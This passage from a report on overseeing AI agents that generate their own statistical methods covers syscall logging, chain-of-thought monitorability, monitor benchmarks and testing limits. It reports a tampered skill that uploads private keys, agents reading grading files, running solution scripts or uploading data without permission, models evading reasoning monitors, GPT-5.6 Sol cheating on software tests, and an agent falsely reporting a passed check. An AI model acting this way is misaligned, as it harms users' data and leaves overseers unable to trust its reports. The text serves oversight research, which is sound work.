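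So about seven alarms in ten are false. The audit is still useful, because only 17 of the 719 runs without an alarm (2.4%) have the fault, compared with 10% of all runs. With the paper alone, only 8.5% of the alarms would be real, so a flagged run would be slightly less likely to have the fault than a run picked at random. For half the alarms to be real, the auditor would have to cut its false alarm rate from 22% to about 9% without missing more faults.

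### What happens inside a helper script

A log of the agent's actions can be complete and still omit most of what happened on the computer. The harness writes one entry for each action, containing the command and its output. As Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentSpy*, a command that starts a helper script produces one entry, however many files the script opens or servers it contacts.

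Their example is a tampered "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The skill checks citations, and an attacker has added an instruction to refresh a cache by running a script. The script uploads the user's private keys, which give access to other computers, and then performs the normal citation check. The agent's log contains a single command, which finished without an error, but the operating system's record shows a program opening the key file and then connecting to an unfamiliar server.

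AgentSpy collects this second record by running the agent in an isolated virtual machine and logging system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system to start another program, open a file or connect to a network. The log covers every program the agent starts, directly or through a script, and does not rely on the agent's own account. The researchers found no significant slowdown, but with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one.

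The researchers used the tool to look for behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Three language models attempted each of 77 tasks three times, and in 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers inspected the system records of these successful runs. In 16 of the 88 combinations (18%), the agent did something unrelated to the task in at least one run, most often contacting an online service that it did not need. In six, all with the same model, it read the files used for grading. In 15 combinations (17%), it reached the result without some or all of the expert guidance supplied with the task, and in two it ran the benchmark's own solution script.

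One of the successful runs shows why a correct answer is weak evidence of a sound method. The agent had to find the made-up references in a bibliography. The guidance called for checking each reference's DOI, a unique identifier for publications, in the database Crossref. The agent searched Crossref for the titles instead and got only loose matches for three references. Its web searches returned no titles, and the script for searching Google Scholar failed to run. The agent concluded that the three were fake because their DOIs looked odd and it had found no exact match. That was correct, and the run passed all nine tests. The same reasoning could lead an agent to label a genuine reference fake if Crossref does not list it.

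AgentSpy can also raise an alarm when a program breaks a fixed rule, for example by reading a private key or contacting an unapproved server. The researchers tried one attack from each of five categories, with five runs per attack. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of these. It raised no alarm in the other seven runs, or in 25 further runs with the harmful instruction removed. All four misses involved the same attack, which changed a project's settings so that the agent might later send code to an attacker. The change stayed inside the folder where the agent was allowed to write, so it broke no rule. Five attacks are too few to estimate how many others AgentSpy would miss.

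Rules about servers would also help when nobody has attacked the agent. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public website without permission to get a web address it could cite. If the sepsis agent did this with patient records, the hospital would have a serious data breach, and the final report might show only a normal-looking citation.

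An overseer can learn little about the analysis from the system record. AgentSpy logs when a file is opened but not each read from it, to keep the log manageable. The sepsis agent's program opens the same file and writes a table of results whether it uses all 4,000 patients or leaves out 310. To discover that patients are missing, an overseer has to read the code or compare the number of records before and after each step.

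### What written reasoning can reveal

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model reads this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to read the grading files. The text can reveal intentions that no other record contains. For example, Miao and colleagues needed it to see that agents with opposite beliefs interpreted nearly the same regression result in opposite ways.

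The written reasoning is an output of the model's calculations, not a record of them. The model can omit a consideration that influenced its choice, or write a justification for a choice it would have made anyway. The sepsis agent might write that it left out patients on antibiotics because their marker values are unreliable. That is a good reason, but the overseer can't tell from the text whether the agent would have left them out if the result had already been positive. She can rerun the code with those patients included to see how much the exclusion changes the result, whatever the agent's reason was.

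*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability in its title. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect the behaviour they are looking for. Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. For example, a model's written reasoning could omit most of its steps but still include its plan to open the grading files, which is enough for a monitor to detect cheating.

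In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease" from earlier models and significantly lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the explanation that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. OpenAI tested the model under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, which gave it an incentive to evade the monitor.

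In its safety overview, OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that it based this finding largely on tests in which it told the model to evade them, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. It found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. OpenAI tested its own model, but the main result is more credible because it is unfavourable to the company.

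The result matters because OpenAI relies on this kind of monitoring. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents, and the company released Astra with additional monitoring of the same kind. Fortune (2026) reports a longer-term concern about Astra's "looped Transformer" design, which can pass its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reason in a form that people can't read.

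The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that made it easier to predict from a model's reasoning whether its final answer would be safe. The improvement appeared on three collections of harmful requests and with two monitoring models. But the trained model had only seven billion parameters, and the method may not work as well on a much larger one. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, instead propose confining dangerous abilities to separate compartments of the network and monitoring when the model uses them.

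None of these tests measures whether a model describes its statistical method accurately. For a method-generating system, losing readable reasoning matters less when the analysis happens in code that the overseer can read and rerun, and more when the model makes a judgment without code, such as deciding from doctors' notes which patients had sepsis on arrival. Some providers also return the reasoning in encrypted form, as Bühler and colleagues note, so a hospital can't read it.

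### Finding the decisions that need attention

Keeping all these records is much easier than reading them. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, collected 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, averaging about 54,000 tokens each. At three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, an average session would take nearly three hours to read, and the longest would take about 17 hours. By comparison, Miao and colleagues' agents finished a run of 100 specifications in about 15 minutes.

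An overseer therefore needs help to find the few decisions that could change the conclusion. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to test whether language models can provide this help in software projects. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several requirements from a project's documentation, and the monitor has to find the behaviour in the code that the remaining text does not cover. One deleted rule concerned how to score unanswered questions, which could reverse a ranking of models.
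- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in the code so that it no longer matched the documentation but still passed all the existing tests. In one example, the program accepts answers with a similar meaning instead of requiring an exact match.
- FeedbackTrace uses the real sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision that caused the objection and cite the evidence for it.

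Eight models served as monitors. Given the unprocessed record of the real sessions, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. For the three models examined by session length, the rate averaged 67% on the shortest third of sessions and 42% on the longest third.

Sun and colleagues then reorganised the records with a method called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Software that uses no language model groups each request with the actions and responses that followed it, links related groups, and keeps a pointer to the original passage. With the graph, the monitors cited correct evidence in 37% to 61% of the real sessions, so even the best monitor missed it in about four sessions out of ten. The method also helped in most other comparisons.

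False alarms were a greater problem. In a separate test, half the sessions contained a decision the user should have known about and half did not. Using the reorganised records, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the first group but also 84% of the second, so the user could learn very little from its alarms. GLM-5.3 flagged only 16% of the second group, but it caught just 54% of the important decisions. If one session in ten contained such a decision, about 11% of Luna's alarms and 27% of GLM-5.3's would be correct.

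The monitors often failed even when they had seen the relevant evidence. Sun and colleagues traced the errors of three models and found that the monitor had seen the relevant passage in roughly 70% to 80% of failures in the two code-based parts, and in every failure in the real sessions. In these cases, the monitor did not recognise what the passage meant for the user. Better search would fix only the failures in which the monitor had not seen the passage.

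The researchers also had the coding agent Codex use a version of their method to review its own work on five research tasks. In one task, the agent could add 80 training examples that raised a classifier's score from 86 to 90 correct out of 120. It added them and reported the improvement when it worked without the review, but with the review it traced where the examples came from, found that eight were slightly altered copies of validation records, and kept the original classifier. In another task, an agent without the review reported that a check of an online service had passed, although the program had only reused a stored response and never contacted the service. The researchers ran each task once with the review and once without, and they chose the tasks because similar failures had happened before, so the results show how such a review can work but not how often it succeeds. AgentMonBench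 tests models as monitors and does not measure whether people make better decisions with their help.

### The limits of human review

A person still has to decide which alarms are real. If each of the 281 alarms in the data-leakage example took an hour to check, the hospital would spend 198 of those 281 hours on sound runs. The reviewer would also need to understand code, statistics and sepsis. A programmer may not know that a laboratory records very low values as "below the detection limit", and a doctor may not notice that the code turns those entries into zeros.

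Mitchell and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with agents also wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Agents ask for permission so often that people begin to approve requests without reading them (approval fatigue). People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and to agree with it more readily if they see it before forming their own view (anchoring). As they do less of the underlying work themselves, they lose the skill to judge it, and newcomers may never acquire that skill. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation, because as machines do more of the work, operators become less prepared for the rare times when they have to take over.

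Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate agents using signs of user approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. The mechanism is plausible, but they have not measured it.

Their evidence is strongest for the claim that people take shortcuts. In a study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to tell them what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. AgentSpy and SilentSwap both show why the second assumption is unsafe. Other studies the paper cites found that people take a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

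The claim that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of skill has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who performed colonoscopies after working with AI, an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and software developers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged. The observational study can't rule out other causes, and writing an essay is very different from checking an agent's analysis.

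One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns documents, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the plan is still unfolding. This reply is weaker for the sepsis analysis, because the statistician can read the code at her own pace after a run has finished, and her difficulty is the number of runs.

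Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but argue that they would not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong, few people read them closely, and no interface can make up for exhaustion or missing expertise. The AgentMonBench results are consistent with this view. The monitors did better when the evidence was better organised, but most of their remaining errors were failures of judgment, even though the monitors were language models, which do not get tired.

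An organisation can at least measure how often its reviewers catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output, much as airports test their screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The hospital group could add a faulty exclusion rule to some of the analyses and count how often the statistician notices. It would need many such tests, because if she caught 15 of 20 errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be between about 51% and 91%.

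Review times are easier to collect. If the statistician spends less and less time on each analysis while approving the same share, or spends no more time on complicated analyses than on simple ones, she may have stopped reading carefully. But timing her is a form of workplace surveillance, and once she knows about it, she can leave an analysis open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues also propose that reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's. The statistician would list the patients she would exclude and compare her list with the code, which would make an unexplained gap of 310 patients hard to overlook.

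## How can a system be tested when its methods do not exist yet?

To estimate how often the sepsis agent will be wrong in future, the group has to test it on many cases and count the failures. The hospital cannot get this estimate by reviewing runs one at a time.

Suppose the group gives the agent 300 different analysis questions, an expert checks every answer, and all the answers are right. The true failure rate p could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean runs, at 95% confidence, is the solution of

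(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the group can claim a failure rate below about 1%. It would need about 3,000 clean runs to claim a rate below 0.1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Each run in the experiment by Miao and colleagues cost $1.68, and at that price 3,000 runs would cost about $5,000. But if an expert needs an hour to check each analysis, the group would also have to pay for 3,000 hours of work.

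Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's beliefs. Suppose a tester thinks a model's rate of harmful output is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, 520 trials with no harmful output should lower her probability that the rate is 1% from 50% to 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers her probability of the higher rate only to 44%. A test of this size therefore provides very weak evidence about rare failures, even though it is good evidence about common ones.

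### New cases and a growing library

The rule of three can still apply when the agent writes new methods, because each test run checks its result for one question and one dataset, whatever method it uses. If next year's questions and data come from the same mix as the test cases, and the agent has not changed, the 1% limit also applies to the methods it writes next year.

In practice, both conditions are hard to meet. People use code-writing agents partly because they can take on questions nobody planned for. If 4% of next year's questions need a kind of analysis the tests did not include, and the agent gets half of them wrong, those errors alone add two percentage points to the failure rate, twice the limit the group claimed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that statistical limits for agents on multi-step tasks hold only under assumptions that audits do not test.

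The cases also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 runs use only ten datasets, and the agent tends to get a dataset either right every time or wrong every time. Those runs then count as only ten trials, and ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes this problem in developers' published safety results, some of which come from repeated attempts at one task. It adds that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer gives neither the number of trials nor the rounding.

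An agent changes when it saves new methods. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, gave three agents 486 office tasks each, first without skills and then with each of three skill libraries. Across the comparisons, the libraries turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures. Sometimes the agent never opened a skill, but the skill's short description in its prompt appeared to change what it did. Tank and Nama attribute 14 of the 81 new failures on one benchmark to this effect.

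Some of those failures may be due to chance, because the agents attempted each task only once per condition. About 20% of the results changed when the agents received a library, and a similar share of the small agent's results in *One Run Is Not Enough* changed between identical runs. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the net gain of 229 is better evidence of an effect than the 324 losses. But only three of the 18 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and all three involved the same agent and benchmark.

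A saved method can also stop working even if nobody has edited it. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes saved methods, called skills, that fail because an outside software package or service has changed. The paper's tool, SkillGuard, extracts each skill's assumptions about its surroundings and checks whether they are still true. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases, which the paper uses to calculate an upper limit of 0.6% on the false-alarm rate. With the best language model tested, it detected 76% of known changes.

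If the hospital tests the agent in March, when it has 50 saved functions, it can't assume that the result still applies in June, when it has 400. *Skill-V* (2026) observes that existing systems of this kind rarely re-examine their stored skills, and proposes attaching testable criteria to each one. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends turning every failure in use into a permanent test case. These tests can catch old failures that return, but they can't reveal new kinds of failure.

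### What people can test in advance

The group can test the verifier, the check that decides whether to accept a generated method. The verifier can stay the same while the methods change, so the results of testing it remain useful for longer. The statistician could collect analyses that experts have already judged, run them through the verifier, and count how many faulty ones it accepts and how many sound ones it rejects. Suppose 20% of the agent's analyses are faulty, and the verifier misses a tenth of these and rejects 5% of the sound ones. The share of accepted analyses that are faulty is then

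(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6%

This estimate depends on which faults the statistician collected. A check that only confirms that code runs, like the execution check in Test-Time Tool Evolution, would accept a routine that turns "below the detection limit" into zero. A verifier can also reject good work that its designers did not foresee. The automatic grader in one of Tank and Nama's benchmarks could not calculate several newer spreadsheet functions, so it failed correct formulas that used them. Tank and Nama had to re-grade 226 results.

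Simulated data have a known answer, which real research data lack. The statistician can generate 4,000 artificial patients in whom a high marker value doubles the risk of sepsis, and see whether the agent's estimate is close to two. She can also generate 100 datasets in which the marker has no effect. An agent that runs one valid test on each, at the usual 5% threshold, should report a link in about five of them, and chance would produce more than ten only about 1% of the time. If the agent reports 20, it is probably trying several specifications and choosing the most favourable. Miao and colleagues used the same idea when they shuffled the immigration figures. However, a simulation includes only the difficulties its author thought of. If the artificial records always give the right time for the onset of sepsis, the test can't show how the agent handles late entries.

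Testers can also plant faults in real data. The group might duplicate 200 patients, record some laboratory values in the wrong unit, or add a column that reveals the diagnosis, and count how often the agent notices before it reports a result. A few hard tests that separate good agents from bad ones can be more informative than thousands of easy ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an unsafe system fails a test 90% of the time and an acceptable one fails it 10% of the time. Passing that test once is as informative as passing about 4,400 trials in a row of a test that the two systems fail 0.1% and 0.05% of the time. These percentages are invented, so the hospital would have to measure its own.

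*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a planted-fault test for saved methods. The researchers gave agents a mix of harmful and harmless tasks and let them save skills from both. They then erased everything except the skill library and set new, harmless tasks, so that any change in behaviour had to come from the library. The agents saved unsafe procedures in all 21 combinations of agent and learning method, and the harm carried over to the new tasks in 15 of them.

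*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) recommended automated safety checks on tools that agents make or reuse, but did not test them. Mao and colleagues later tested checks on skills, both when the agent saved a skill and when it retrieved one. The share of new tasks with harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. All their agents used the same language model, and they tested the checks on only one of the agents.

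Repeated runs on the same question measure consistency. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends a measure called pass^k, which counts a case as passed only if all k repeats succeed. An agent that succeeds in 95% of independent runs will pass five in a row only 77% of the time. But five successes in a row on a single case are weak evidence of reliability, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Comparing versions of an agent takes even more runs. When success rates differ by five to ten percentage points, establishing which option is best takes hundreds or thousands of runs per option, according to *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026). Consistency also does not show that a method is correct, since an agent that turns the same laboratory entries into zeros every time is perfectly consistent.

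### Checking a program once it exists

Once the agent has written its code, the group can test that particular program before anyone uses the result. The statistician can run it on simulated patient data and see whether changing an irrelevant column changes the answer.

Ideally, she would have software that reads any program and determines whether it behaves correctly. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, rules out a perfect version of this. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

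Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever delete a patient record. Take any program A, and write a program B that first runs A in a sealed simulation, where it can't touch the records, and then deletes one. B deletes a record only if A finishes, so the checker's answer about B would reveal whether A ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

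Useful checks are still possible under the theorem. A checker may return "unknown" for some programs, and the hospital can refuse to run those. The hospital can also require the agent to write in a restricted language that allows certain checks. Many questions about the sepsis script can be answered without a proof, because the script handles 4,000 records and stops, and anyone can count how many it left out.

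Rice's theorem also applies to programs written by people, so it is not a particular objection to generated methods. In practice, though, generated methods take more work to verify. An engineer can spend a month proving something about a fixed pipeline, and the proof will cover every patient. An agent's new code needs a new proof each time, which is realistic only if software writes the proof.

Proof has a large advantage over sampling when failures are rare. By the rule of three, testers who only sample inputs need about three billion clean runs to show that a program fails less than once in a billion. Ray and Thakkar (2026) combine the two methods in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*. In one example, a safety monitor receives whole numbers and can fail only on those of 50 or more. A solver, which is a program that reasons about whole sets of inputs, proves that the monitor is safe for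 all smaller numbers, which make up 99.43% of its inputs. Their tool then samples only from the remaining 0.57%, where each run is about 175 times as informative. In experiments on programs with rare, concentrated failures, the tool needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

The tool works best on programs with whole-number inputs, simple arithmetic and a known distribution for each input. Much statistical code is therefore beyond what it can prove. For that code, it reports a wider range for the failure rate, which is less useful but still valid.

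A proof also requires a precise statement of what the program should do. A solver might prove that the agent's script removes exactly those patients who received antibiotics before their blood sample. But analyzing the code cannot show whether the script should remove them, which is a medical and statistical question.

### Agents that check their own work

The statistician would have much less to review if the agent could judge its own analyses and pass on only the doubtful ones. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately agents estimate their own success. Three models attempted 100 software repair tasks. A second agent running on the same model then read each finished repair and estimated the probability that it was correct. Hidden tests determined whether each repair was actually correct.

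| Model | Actual success | Average prediction for finished work | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

AUROC here measures how well the estimates separate successful repairs from failed ones, and 0.5 again means guessing. The low values are a more serious problem than the overconfidence. If Gemini's estimates are 55 points too high on average, a user can subtract 55 points, but she still won't know which repairs failed.

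The agent's predictions separated successes from failures slightly better when it made them before any work had begun, although the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair reassures the reviewer. In one case where the repair failed, an agent that had not seen a repair put the chance of success at 45% and named the main difficulty, while an agent that saw the finished code put it at 82%.

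When the reviewer was told to look for bugs, the share of failed repairs that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for failed repairs than for successful ones, but the difference could be chance. For GPT, all the estimates fell by about the same amount, so the agent became more cautious but no better at finding errors. Adding more models is not a simple remedy either, because the three models agreed before starting work on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

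These models are from 2025, and newer ones may judge their work better. The reviewers were also severely limited because they could read the code but not run it. An agent that runs its sepsis analysis on simulated patients has evidence that these reviewers lacked. But the test must be based on something other than the agent's own assumptions. Test-Time Tool Evolution does not meet this requirement, because it generates the examples used to test its own functions.

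### When cheating spoils the measurement

A system that devises its own methods may also find a way to pass a test without doing the task. In June 2026, this prevented METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, from reliably measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the best-known scales of AI ability, the 50% time horizon for software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model itself runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

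METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how it scored those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
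| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting the attempts as failures could underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

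The same could happen in the hospital's tests. If the agent can open the file that records the true effect in the simulated patients, it can report a risk ratio of two without analysing anything. The group should keep the answers out of the agent's reach, save the trace, and decide before the test how to score a run that breaks the rules.

### What makes a system open-ended?

Tests become outdated fastest for a system that never stops producing new things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define such systems from the point of view of an observer who studies what the system produces and tries to predict what will come next. They call each product, such as a program or a design, an artifact. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after studying the artifacts up to time t, and let E stand for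 the average. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops studying will always meet something harder to predict.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who studies for longer predicts better.

A television that shows random static is not open-ended, because the viewer soon learns all she can about it. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels is not open-ended either. It may continue to surprise her, but what she has seen doesn't help her predict the next channel. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn the principles.

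A system that generates its own methods is not necessarily open-ended. The sepsis agent writes a new analysis for every dataset, but a statistician who has read fifty of them may predict the next one quite well. Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset, although it may seem open-ended to people because they can't remember all the data. A system can also be open-ended for only a limited time. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of simulated tasks, produced new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off.

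Because the system is novel under this definition, any fixed set of tests eventually stops representing what it does. Testers can improve their tests if they keep studying the system, since it is also learnable.

### Should safety come before deployment?

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, the central argument is that safety is not something developers can establish once. If R(A) is the expected harm from artifact A, judged with what the observer knows today, an early artifact may have R(A) below the acceptable limit and a later one may exceed it. A certificate based on the early artifacts would then be misleading. Sheth and colleagues list seven risks:

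- Unpredictability: people cannot foresee which new artifacts will be harmful.
- Loss of control: guidance that worked at one stage may fail as the system and its environment change.
- Misalignment: the system's values may drift away from those of its designers.
- Poor traceability: small early differences can grow, so people can't easily reproduce or explain a result.
- Wasted resources: a long search may find nothing useful. A system called FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a better rule for packing items into bins.
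- Social harm: discoveries may come faster than institutions can adapt, with nobody clearly responsible for the damage.
- Trade-offs: developers cannot maximise speed, novelty and safety together.

The examples support the general concern better than the claim that open-endedness causes the problem. In one, the agent OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after it lost an earlier instruction to ask first. Deleting emails is not novel, and any agent with limited memory and inbox access could do the same. Sheth and colleagues cite OpenClaw's public collection of more than 5,400 skills, in which an audit found 512 vulnerabilities, as evidence of the trade-off. These figures show that the collection grew faster than its security, but not that this was unavoidable.

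Hughes and colleagues also see serious dangers, but want researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem", for two main reasons. The right safeguards may depend on how a system works, so people can't finish designing them before it exists. On their view, keeping people informed is also part of making the system work, because if its products become too complex for people to understand, it is no longer learnable, and so no longer open-ended, for them.

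The definitional argument is weaker than it looks, because people can learn from a system and still be harmed by it, as a chemist might be by a program that keeps discovering new poisons. A company can also profit from a system that nobody understands, whether or not the system meets the definition. The argument about design is stronger, because nobody can test a verifier against the mistakes of an agent that has not been built.

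The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Sheth and colleagues say at one point that the risks need attention before further development, but they later explain that they do not want to restrict development broadly. They mainly object to unconstrained use where failures could be severe or irreversible. Hughes and colleagues mainly discuss research, so a developer could follow both positions by building the system and its safeguards together in a closed environment and releasing it only after testing.

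How much a closed environment can reveal is still disputed. If the important failures appear only with real users, some deployment is necessary to find them, and waiting for complete assurance would mean waiting indefinitely. Sheth and colleagues consider the related objection that safety measures may be ineffective or too restrictive, and reply that early analysis can prevent both harm and excessive regulation later. This supports doing the analysis but doesn't establish how much evidence should be enough for release.

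### Does an unpredictable method mean unpredictable harm?

Predicting a method and predicting its consequences are different tasks, although Sheth and colleagues infer from the unpredictability of future artifacts that people will struggle to anticipate harm. Hughes and colleagues use AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as an example of an open-ended system. It made moves that experts did not expect, but it was clear in advance that the worst any move could do was lose a game. If no method available to a system can cause more than a certain amount of harm, the expected harm can't exceed that amount, however surprising the method is.

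Predictable methods can also have unpredictable effects. The statistician's fixed pipeline always drops patients who have no marker value, but the bias this causes can grow without her noticing if doctors change which patients they test.

How the sepsis agent can be tested depends on how it could cause harm. If it works on a copy of the records in a sealed environment, no analysis it writes can delete the originals or send any records to an outside server, provided the seal holds. The group can establish this without predicting what code the agent will write. But the seal does not protect patients if doctors rely on a wrong conclusion and give antibiotics too late.

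Here unpredictable methods do make the harm harder to predict, because a new method can contain a kind of mistake that the verifier's tests did not include. Suppose the verifier caught 90% of the collected faults but catches only 30% of the new kind. If 20% of the agent's analyses are still faulty, but all the faults are now of the new kind, the share of accepted analyses that are wrong rises from 2.6% to about 16%.

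## How can people limit such a system and keep it useful?

The sepsis agent can use a Python interpreter to change any part of the analysis, so people have to decide which parts it may change. Ang and colleagues recommend deciding this separately for seven kinds of choice: data, methods, parameters, statistics, execution, interpretation and reporting. A single autonomy rating would hide large differences, because one "autonomous" system may only run a workflow that a researcher has approved, while another selects the patients, revises the model and writes the conclusion.

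An agent's freedom over a choice should depend on whether people can undo the choice, how much a mistake would change the conclusion, and how sensitive the data are. The sepsis agent can safely try ten cut-offs for a "high" marker value if it works on a copy of the records, keeps all ten results and labels them exploratory. If it bases a recommendation to doctors on one cut-off and discards the results from the other nine, nobody can see how much the recommendation depends on the cut-off.

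Applied to the sepsis analysis, these criteria might give the following division:

| Authority | Choices | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may decide alone | Repairing a file path, converting patient numbers to one format, designing a plot | Easy to undo, no effect on the answer |
| The agent may decide but must report | How to treat extreme marker values during exploration, which package to use when another will not install, how many specifications to try | May affect the answer, but a reviewer can check it afterwards |
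| The agent needs approval | Excluding patients, widening the 48-hour window, changing the main statistical model, saving a routine for later studies | Changes the question, the main result or future studies |
| The agent may not do it | Opening the held-out records, overwriting the originals, sending patient data to an outside server, editing the log or the verifier | Irreversible, or would disable another limit |

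The computing environment can enforce most of the last row, because an operating system can block access to a file or server. It can't enforce the scientific limits in the same way, because the agent can widen the window from 48 hours to 72 with an ordinary edit to a script it is allowed to change. For those limits, a person or a program has to compare the code with an approved plan.

### Plans and data that the agent has not seen

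Prespecification means fixing the analysis in writing before anyone sees the data. A system that devises methods as it works can still meet this requirement if exploration has its own stage. The hospital group could give the agent 2,000 of the 4,000 records and let it try any method on them. The agent would then write a complete plan for the statistician to review and finalize, and the harness would run that plan once on the other 2,000 records. If the plan contains one valid test, the false-alarm rate stays at 5% however many specifications the agent tried during exploration.

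Halving the number of records reduces statistical power and makes a confidence interval about 41% wider. If a test on all 4,000 records would detect a real effect 80% of the time, a test on 2,000 would detect it only about half the time. The group could instead explore all 4,000 and test the plan on next year's patients, which would preserve the power but take a year.

Waiting also gives better protection. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that preregistration (depositing the plan before collecting data) depends on the data not yet existing. Existing records may have influenced the plan, for instance if the statistician remembers an earlier analysis of them.

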